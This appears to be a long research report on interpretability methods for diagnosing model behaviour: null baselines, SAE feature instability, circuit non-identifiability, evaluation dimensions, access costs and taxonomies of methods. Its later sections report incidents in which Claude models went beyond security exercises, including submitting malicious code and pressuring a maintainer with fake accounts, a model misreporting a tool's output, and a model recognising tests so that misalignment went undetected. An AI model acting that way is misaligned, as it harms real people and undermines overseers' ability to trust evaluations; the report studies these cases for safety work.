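If 20 random networks all score lower than the real one, $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048. This takes little computation because it doesn't require retraining the model. Other nulls include shuffled labels, a network with only one block reset, and an early checkpoint. A low $p$-value is evidence only against the null that the researchers chose. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

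### Meanings that change with the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

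To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was a top ten or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top tens and in 14% of the random samples. But they found one in 82% of the top tens for random directions. A clear pattern is therefore not evidence that a neuron is special. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close to each other and share a topic.

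Some meanings did carry over across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and counted common words. In any one dataset, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency across the groups, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.6% of pairs, the trend had the same direction in all four datasets. Their "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final sentence vector, not neurons in an MLP, so the result may not apply equally to the neurons that Tigges and colleagues describe.

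Biderman and colleagues recommend testing interpretations under controlled distribution shift, by changing the data so that the proposed mechanism should still work but rival explanations should fail. For neuron 221, a researcher could rewrite questions about songs in the style of a novel, and write Quora-style questions about other subjects. If the neuron detects questions about songs, only the rewritten song questions should activate it strongly.

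Even a modest shift can expose a large error. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) considers an explanation that fails in a rare region $A$ of the inputs. If a share $\lambda$ of the new data comes from $A$ and the rest follows the old distribution, the probability of $A$ becomes

$$(1-\lambda)P(A)+\lambda .$$

When $\lambda=0.2$, an explanation that is wrong on 1% of the old inputs is wrong on 20.8% of the new ones, even though the model hasn't changed. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that in a small-network experiment, a fixed SAE's explanations became steadily less faithful as the inputs moved away from its training data.

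### Features that change with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its pair's cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. For a smaller Pythia model, 42% were shared, and even among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the others.

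Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted well where it was active. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to letters inside longer words. So a good description doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap between runs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Size may explain part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller models and smaller SAEs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing stable features damaged the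 model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable features of different runs also occupied similar regions of activation space. If a concept occupies a plane, any two non-parallel directions in that plane can describe it, and each SAE may learn a different pair. A claim about the whole plane could then hold in every run even though a claim about one of the directions would not.

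### Two circuits for the same behaviour

More data or more seeds don't help when two explanations predict exactly the same observations. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher looks for a circuit by setting every unit outside it to 0. The circuit with only $A$ reproduces the output perfectly, and so does the circuit with only $B$. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle the matter, because the two are the same size. Forcing a unit to 1 does:

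| Test | Real network | Only $A$ | Only $B$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=0$, force $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X=0$, force $B$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units gets every row right. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a network that has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers, with an average of 536 ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. They also tested two different algorithms by swapping internal values between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both passed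 perfectly, in 159 different placements within the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Many of these explanations may differ only slightly, for example by one redundant neuron, so the totals may exaggerate the number of real rivals. Two different algorithms that both pass a causal test are harder to dismiss. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, so the problem might be smaller in language models, but nobody has shown that it disappears at that scale.

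### Five ways to test an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose to evaluate every method on the same five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the components' real effects? | Correlation between the scores and the effects of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a clear effect |
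| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance without them, with only them, and on other tasks |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much better people predict the model with it than without it |

If $M$ measures performance on the behaviour and $S$ is the set of components, two of the causal measures are

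$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M(\text{without }S)}{M(\text{whole model})},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M(\text{only }S)}{M(\text{whole model})}.$$

In the example with two copying units, consider accuracy on inputs where $X=1$. Unit $A$ has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0, because $B$ takes over when $A$ is off. The pair scores 1 on both. The formulas can mislead when a model can get some answers right by guessing. If removing some components reduces accuracy on a four-option test from 80% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, the ability is gone, but the necessity score is only 0.69.

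Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each result with the result for the same number of random components, and reporting all five dimensions, not just the favourable ones. They accept that a full evaluation is expensive, especially the human studies, and that any threshold for success may be arbitrary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) would go further, requiring tests on at least dozens of tasks before deployment.

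### One claim from each family

One explanation based on training is that induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning. This claim holds up well across seeds and in causal tests on small models without MLPs, but we don't know how completely it explains in-context learning in large models. A convincing control experiment would delay some other component that forms in the same window. If in-context learning then came just as late as it does when induction heads are delayed, the effect would not be specific to induction heads.

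The claim that a "toxic persona" feature controls emergent misalignment has stronger support on some dimensions than on others. Steering with the feature causes harmful answers, which supports causal validity. But in open models, Vetter and colleagues found that the change in a feature's activation did not predict the feature's effect, so the activation change would be a poor measure of importance. To test stability, researchers could retrain the SAE and look for a matching feature. For a null comparison, they could steer with random features and random directions, at strengths that make the answers equally incoherent. Vetter and colleagues' comparison with random features already covers part of this test.

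Arora and colleagues' circuit of about 200 neurons for choosing between "is" and "are" passes their tests of sufficiency and necessity. They compare it with random sets of 200 neurons from the same layers with similar typical activations. This baseline is easy to beat because most random neurons have little to do with verbs. A test of specificity would be more informative: does removing the circuit also damage choices unrelated to agreement? The circuit is weakest on human interpretability because of its size.

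To test their claim that relevant training documents cause correct answers, Kandpal and colleagues deleted such documents and retrained the model. The matching null is to delete the same amount of text at random, retrain, and compare accuracy on the same questions, with several seeds for each version. This would separate the effect of losing relevant documents from the effect of a shorter run. Claims about single documents need a null just as much, since influence functions can be far off there. Biderman and colleagues report that when a model seems to have memorised a text after seeing it once, it has often reconstructed a template or a common pattern. A model trained without that text might therefore produce the same words.

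### Is a useful explanation good enough?

An explanation doesn't have to be unique or complete to be useful. Paulo and Belrose call the features of an SAE a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Makelov et al. (2023) warned of an "interpretability illusion", in which patching a direction changes a model's output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions by that definition. According to Méloux and colleagues, they also argued that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and manipulate the model.

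This reply is convincing when the aim is a repair that people can test directly. For example, OpenAI's repair with a "helpful assistant" feature works whether or not losing that feature caused the problem. But *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) points out that controlling a model's behaviour is not enough to identify the circuit behind it. The difference matters when conditions change, as when the protection that Ustaomeroglu and Qu got from blocking features did not last under longer training.

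Claims that an explanation is useful also need to be tested against a null baseline. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* used an SAE to detect how fine-tuning changes a model's activations, and found a change much larger than the differences between runs with different seeds. When the researchers replaced the SAE with random directions, the method detected the change about as well. They tried only one random set, but concluded that their result was not evidence about the SAE's features. This also means the detector works without a trained SAE, so it needs less compute.

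## Which family should be tried first, and how are they combined in practice?

An investigator with a misbehaving model should usually start by varying the test questions, because this requires only the model's outputs and very little work. The next step depends on the results and on how much of the model and its training history the investigator can access.

### Access and cost

By a common rule of thumb, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to process one token. Training on a token takes about $6N$, because calculating the gradients takes twice as much work again. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the rule gives these rough costs:

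| Task | Access needed | Cost as a share of one full training run |
|---|---|---|
| Ask 1,000 questions, at 500 tokens each | Outputs | 1/12,000,000 |
| Record activations on the same questions and fit a probe | Weights | About the same |
| Estimate every neuron's effect on the answers | Weights | 1/4,000,000 |
| Ask the questions at 154 checkpoints | Checkpoints | 1/80,000 |
| Train an SAE with 131,000 features on a billion tokens | Weights | 1/4,000 |
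| Calculate gradients for 10 million training passages of 500 tokens | Weights and training data | 1/400 |
| Delete some documents and retrain from the start | Training data and code | 1 for each random seed |
| Trace one output through the whole run with MAGIC | Everything | 3 to 5 |

Retraining takes much less compute when the behaviour comes from fine-tuning. Repeating a fine-tuning run on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 1/670,000 of the compute used for the original training. The table doesn't include people's time, which can cost more than the computing when somebody has to read thousands of feature descriptions.

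An outside auditor can often only send prompts and read the replies. That is enough to reword questions, write new ones and compare versions of a model, but not to search its training data or test its internal mechanism. Access to activations helps. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with plain-language descriptions of its activations found the root cause more often, and some did so without seeing the training data. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that agents with these descriptions succeeded only 12–15% of the time, four to five times the baseline rate.

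Someone studying an open model has the weights and a growing supply of free tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code for an improved Jacobian lens, along with ready-made lenses and an online demonstration on a Qwen model. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* offers similar tools for describing activations in sentences. If the developer has also published the model from before fine-tuning, the researcher can compare the two versions neuron by neuron, as Shone and Dunlap did, without labels or further training. Questions about training data are harder to answer because many open models are released without it, though Pythia and OLMo include it.

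Developers have access to everything in the table, though they will seldom retrain a large model to test one idea. They also have records of what their models have done. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan, which took little compute, looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe.

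### A drop in accuracy on reworded questions

Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, but only 70% after someone rewords them.

1. **Compare the answers in pairs.** Say 30 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If rewording had no effect, the 40 changes should split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40}\approx 6.3$. The actual difference is 20, more than three standard deviations. Then check that each reworded question still has the same answer. If unclear wording explains the drop, the test is at fault and the investigation can stop.
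2. **Write new questions in the original style, at the same difficulty.** If the model does badly on these too, it may have memorised the originals, so search the training data for them. If it does well, the new wording is the likelier cause.
3. **Change one feature of the wording at a time,** such as its length, its tone or the order of the facts, until one change accounts for most of the drop.
4. **Find a direction in the activations that separates the two wordings, and steer against it.** If accuracy recovers, the model could answer all along and the wording got in the way. If it doesn't, test checkpoints or larger models to see whether the skill ever extended beyond the familiar wording.

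A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) follows much of this pattern. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 100% to 48.1% when the wording suggested a harmful purpose. Steering a single feature associated with refusal raised it to 93%. The model already had the knowledge to answer most of these questions, so more training data on the subject would have been the wrong fix.

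### A strange habit after an update

1. **Run the old and new versions on the same prompts, with the same settings.** Also swap their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. If the habit moves with the system prompt, the weights aren't the cause.
2. **Search the checkpoints by halving.** With 1,000 checkpoints between the two versions, about ten tests can find where the habit begins, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$. This works only if the habit persists once it has appeared. If it grew slowly, suspect the overall mix of data more than a single faulty batch.
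3. **Read the activations just before the habit shows,** in several different conversations, and write down a guess about what sets it off.
4. **Search the data from that stage of training for examples that fit the guess.** If there are none, the cause may be too subtle to recognise by reading, so rank the examples by their gradients.
5. **Remove the suspected examples and repeat that stage of training.** If the habit comes back, return to the third step with a new guess.

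An investigator without checkpoints must skip the second step, and one without the training data must stop after the third. Their explanation of the origin is then a plausible guess, although they can still use steering to test whether the model uses the representation.

### A false statement repeated with confidence

1. **Ask for the fact in several ways,** including in reverse and as a missing word in a passage. If the right answer ever appears consistently, the model has probably stored the fact but fails to recall it, so examine the activations. If it never appears, go to the training data.
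2. **Remove everything else from the prompt,** such as documents, search results and earlier messages. If the false statement disappears, it came from there.
3. **Count how often the training data states the false claim and the true one.** If the false claim is common, the data explains the error. If it is absent, the model may have combined it from similar facts, and the next step is to look for the neurons or directions that favour the wrong word.
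4. **Compare the model with its version from before fine-tuning.** Suppose the earlier version divided its probability among several answers and the later one gives nearly all of it to the false one. Fine-tuning then produced the confidence, so examine how it rewarded answers. If a right answer earned one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earned none, guessing would never have cost the model anything.

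A confident misstatement can look like an attempt to deceive. In the rigged calculator case, Opus 4.6 reported its own answer, 491, as if the tool had returned it. The descriptions of its activations mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. They recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, then testing those with methods that may take more resources, as they did here with SAE features.

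### From activations to training data

The clearest example of combining two families, cited in the survey by Barez and colleagues, began with Opus 4.6 unexpectedly replying in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations led researchers to half-translated training examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which the model had switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions in each one mentioned a language. The language of the reply appeared well before the switch, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. One prompt mentioned vodka, which might have suggested Russian, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

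The match between the faulty examples and the behaviour makes the explanation likely, though only removing the examples and retraining would test it directly. Reading the activations may not have been necessary, because the examples looked exactly like the behaviour and a search for English questions with non-English answers could have found them. The activations were more useful for explaining why the model switched languages, which it apparently did based on a guess about the user's native language.

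The combination should be more valuable when the training examples don't resemble the behaviour. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) points out that when a behaviour is obvious in the training documents, a language model can often find the source by reading them. This is much harder when the signal is faint and spread over the whole dataset. The paper cites experiments by Conmy in which a model trained on another model's responses picked up traits such as negative emotion and a tendency to blackmail, even after filtering removed the documents that obviously displayed the trait. In a test with deliberately poisoned data, the paper's method, GradDiff, identified the planted trait without anyone specifying what to look for.

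### Laboratories turn to immediate problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", practical tests that stand in for those problems.

The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The post stresses that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. Nanda leads the DeepMind team and earlier worked out how the small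 network adds modulo 113.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team used to aim for a full understanding of models' mechanisms but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two priorities are finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The second is becoming more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Starting with a model's outputs still takes little effort, but they may reveal less than they used to.

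One investigation behind this change concerns a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

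Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and studied the model's actions, its written reasoning and its answers to direct questions. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a mistaken belief about the targets doesn't seem to explain all the attacks. But a model can give correct information when asked and still not use it when it acts, as Sonnet 4.5 did with the language of a Spanish passage. Changing the relevant activations during an attack would better test what the model was relying on.

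Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and the earlier break-ins to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two describe how the model behaves. To prevent them in the next model, developers also need to know which data or rewards taught this one to behave that way.

Newer models did better in the exercise, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognised the test. Outputs alone can hardly settle that. Steering the newer models to suppress test recognition, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, would provide some evidence. If the attacks returned, better training could not be the whole explanation.

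### Is complete understanding still worth pursuing?

DeepMind bases the argument for its new approach mainly on its own experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved measures such as reconstruction error, but it was unclear what those improvements meant. Practical tests were more informative, and mostly contradicted the team's prediction that classifiers using a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete reverse-engineering as far out of reach, but doesn't rule out success with more time or claim that everyone should stop trying.

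*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging research by practical scores pushes out work aimed at understanding. Methods that look inside a model take extra work but must compete with simpler methods that don't, so projects survive by beating the baseline rather than by explaining the most. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives another reason to aim for full reverse-engineering. It argues that AI systems and people use different representations and perform different tasks. If so, a researcher who tests only for familiar concepts may miss the ones a model uses.

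A commenter on DeepMind's post adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements. Neither point settles how a particular team should spend the next year. The progress measures for the addition network show what a full explanation can offer, but nobody has explained a large language model nearly as completely.

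For the three diagnoses above, an incomplete explanation is enough if steering or retraining confirms it. Proving that a model has no hidden harmful behaviour is much harder, because nobody can test for behaviours they haven't thought of. Complete understanding would be most useful there, and the case for continuing to pursue it depends largely on whether partial methods can ever give that assurance.

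## Are these the right four families?

An investigator choosing between families needs them to divide the methods sensibly. One way to check the division is to compare it with how other classifications sort the same methods. Three methods that the report places in different families make a good test: a probe, which reads a property from a model's activations; an influence function, which estimates how a training example affected an output; and neuron ablation, which switches off one neuron.

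### Six other ways to sort them

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) classifies methods in three ways. The first is whether a method studies a finished network (passive) or changes the architecture or training to make the network easier to interpret (active). Neuron ablation counts as passive here, even though it changes the network's activations, because it doesn't change the training. The second is whether the method explains by giving similar examples, scoring parts of the input, finding the meaning of hidden units and layers, or extracting logical rules. The third is whether it explains one prediction (local), the whole network (global) or something in between.

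*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveyed over 300 works and sorted methods by the part of the network they help to explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations. This is the closest scheme to the four families, but it leaves out data. It also puts removing a subspace of activations under neurons, but probing, which can find such a subspace, under latent representations.

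The neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any system that processes information at three levels: the problem it solves (computational), the representations and steps it uses (algorithmic), and the physical parts that carry them out (implementation). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the training objective at the computational level, and neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) puts sparse autoencoders at the algorithmic level with probes, because both concern what a model represents. It also describes earlier work that applied Marr's levels to training, where the "algorithm" was the learning algorithm. So a method's level depends partly on whether the system under study is the trained network or the process that produced it.

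*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they attribute an output to parts of the input, training examples or components of the model. Its table of methods doesn't include probes. A probe shows that information is present, but doesn't measure how much anything contributed to the output.

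Barez and colleagues call a method mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions such as ablation or steering. A probe alone meets only the first criterion, but it can become mechanistic if researchers intervene on the direction it finds. Training-data attribution meets neither, in their view, because it attributes the behaviour to the data without examining the computation in between. This seems too strict for some attribution methods. Their first criterion covers learned parameters, and an influence function estimates how a training example affected them. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* traced individual attention heads to training texts and tested the result by retraining.

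The last scheme comes from biology. In 1963, Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, distinguished four questions about a behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) adapts these questions to machines. For machines, function includes the reasons a behaviour spreads. For example, websites that maximise users' engagement may drive out those that don't. Evolution covers how earlier designs constrain later ones.

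Where a work doesn't mention one of the three methods, the table applies its definitions.

| Scheme | Probe | Influence function | Neuron ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four families | Internal representations | Data | Neurons |
| Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues | Passive, hidden units and layers, global | Passive, examples, local | Passive, hidden units and layers, local or global |
| Räuker and colleagues | Latent representations | Outside the scheme | Neurons |
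| Marr's levels, as in Ku and colleagues | Implementation | No clear place | Implementation |
| Zhang, Han and colleagues | No clear place | Data | Component |
| Barez and colleagues | Mechanistic only with an intervention | Not mechanistic | Mechanistic |
| Tinbergen's questions, as in Rahwan and colleagues | Mechanism | Development | Mechanism |

Every scheme that covers both influence functions and neuron ablation separates them, so separating data from the model's internals looks sound. Separating probes from neuron ablation has much less support. Three of the schemes group them together, and Barez and colleagues separate them only until someone tests the probe's direction.

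Of Tinbergen's four questions, representations and neurons both address mechanism, while training and training data both address development. The four families therefore leave out function and evolution. Benchmarks are harder to place. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists them under development, but they are also relevant to function and evolution if developers copy the designs that score well.

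Tinbergen's questions also help explain why answers from different families don't have to compete. Rahwan and colleagues point out that a bird's song depends on both what the bird learned and how its species evolved, so a complete explanation needs both.

### The same technique in different families

Zhang, Han and colleagues argue that attribution methods differ mainly in what they examine and share most of their techniques. Researchers can cover part of an image, retrain without one example or switch off one neuron, and each time measure how the output changes. If $f(S)$ is the output with only the parts in $S$ present, and $A$ contains all of them, then the score for part $i$ is

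$$f(A)-f(A\text{ without }i).$$

All three versions miss redundancy, as with duplicate documents or backup neurons. If either of two parts alone is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, both score 0. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the parts one at a time and averages each part's effect over every possible order. Here the first part added gets 1 and the second gets 0, so each part averages ½.

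Researchers have applied Shapley values to inputs, training data and neurons. Computing them exactly for $n$ parts requires evaluating $2^n$ subsets, and each subset of training data needs its own training run, so in practice researchers use approximations.

Sorting methods by where they look for an explanation can hide that a solution from one family would work in another. But the same score has different practical consequences in different families, because a score of ½ for a neuron describes the existing model, while that score for a document describes what would happen if someone retrained it.

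### Redundant, incomplete or inconsistent

*Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2022) examines ten published taxonomies and finds that each is redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. A taxonomy is redundant if one of its distinctions follows from another, incomplete if it has no place for some methods, and inconsistent if it mixes different kinds of category. For example, Søgaard objects that the scheme of Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues groups hidden units, which are part of the model, with examples and rules, which are forms of explanation. Six methods appeared in more than one of the surveys, and the surveys classified four of them differently.

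*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) found similar problems in eleven papers. Two of these papers distinguish methods that perturb the input from methods that use the network's structure, such as its gradients. One puts the DeepLIFT method in the first group and the Integrated Gradients method in the second, while the other does the reverse.

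More precise definitions can remove such disagreements, but they don't guarantee a useful scheme. Søgaard proposes calling a method global if it has to fit something to a sample of data, and local otherwise. This makes influence functions local and TracIn global, although both estimate how training examples affect an output. Schwalbe and Finzel's *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) merged many overlapping taxonomies into one. Speith also proposes a combined taxonomy, but its categories can overlap. The proposal includes a searchable database and a decision tree for choosing a method.

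The four families have all three faults Søgaard identifies. They are redundant because neurons are part of a model's representations. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) treats single units as one level of detail at which to study representations, alongside whole layers and directions. Setting one neuron to zero is also mathematically the same as ablating the direction with a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere. The dispute over how interpretable neurons are is therefore a dispute within one family about which directions to use.

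Training time and scale are different variables, so combining them in one family is inconsistent, and treating one as a substitute for the other can mislead. For example, Biderman and colleagues cite a finding that a model's own intermediate checkpoints predict what it will have memorised by the end of training better than smaller, fully trained models do.

Training data also differs from test data in that changing it produces a different model, rather than a different score for the same model. Contamination and distribution shift are reasons to study the two together, because both depend on how the training data relates to the test data. But Barez and colleagues discuss contamination as an evaluation problem, separately from training-data attribution, which is probably clearer.

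### What the four families leave out

Circuits don't clearly belong to any of the four families because they can combine attention heads, neurons and the connections between them. Davies and Khakzar distinguish studying what a model represents from studying the operations it performs. In the network that adds modulo 113, the circles are the representation and adding the angles is the operation. The circles fit under internal representations, but the addition doesn't obviously fit in any family.

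Input attribution methods try to identify which words or pixels influenced an output. Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can give very different answers for the same prediction, and that some have been found to give much the same answer even after the model's parameters change. Those methods can hardly explain what the model learned. Some tests of benchmarks are similar to input attribution, such as removing the image from a question to see whether the model still answers correctly, but under the four families these count as data methods.

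Architecture also fits poorly into the four families, although changing it produced some of the clearest results about training. Letting attention keys mix with their neighbours allowed one-layer models to learn in context, and changing the strength of attention affected whether networks learned the Clock or the Pizza method. Rahwan and colleagues count both architecture and the choice of training data as part of development.

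The training objective can explain errors that look strange from the other viewpoints. Ku and colleagues describe experiments by McCoy et al. (2024) in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text.

A model trained to predict text can make better predictions by taking into account how common an answer is. Suppose the evidence from a list favours 29 over 30 by three to one, but 30 is ten times as common in comparable text. By Bayes' rule, the odds are ten to three in favour of 30. The training data can explain why 30 is more likely, but the training objective explains why this affects the model's answer even when the list alone determines the correct one.

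Written reasoning is both an output and an intermediate step. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) sorts methods by when and where people can read a model's states, and it counts written reasoning as readable text only at the model's input and output. But once the model has written a sentence of reasoning, that sentence becomes part of the input for every later token. Researchers can edit the sentence and see whether the answer changes, without access to the activations.

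### Sorting by where researchers can intervene

The best defence of the four families is that each corresponds to a place where researchers can change something. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers test a proposed mechanism by altering it piece by piece to learn what each part contributes. An investigator who knows where to make the change also knows what access the test needs. Räuker and colleagues defend their own scheme on similar grounds, arguing that how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to engineers than whether they use it during or after training. The same reasoning supports keeping training separate from the finished model. Biderman and colleagues note that if a model is starting to memorise sensitive text, developers can change the data before the model has firmly memorised it.

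Followed strictly, however, this principle gives five places instead of four:

| Place | What researchers can change | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which examples the model sees, and in what order | Influence functions, data filtering |
| Training set-up | Architecture, size, objective, length and random seed | Checkpoints, scaling laws |
| Model internals | Weights, neurons, directions and circuits | Probes, sparse autoencoders, ablation |
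| Input | Wording, images and any reasoning written so far | Input attribution |
| Test | Choice of questions and marking rules | Contamination checks, audits of benchmarks |

This list merges neurons with representations, separates the two kinds of data and has a place for what the four families leave out. Size and training time still share a row, but as separate settings. Input and test are hard to separate, because rewording a benchmark question changes both. The list doesn't cover Tinbergen's questions about function and evolution, because researchers can't easily rerun the market or the history that made one design common.

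Some studies would still belong in more than one row. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* changed the training data and measured the effect on attention heads. BLOCK-EM used features inside the model to change the training objective, then measured the effect on answers. Recording both where researchers intervened and where they measured the result would describe such studies better than assigning each to one family.
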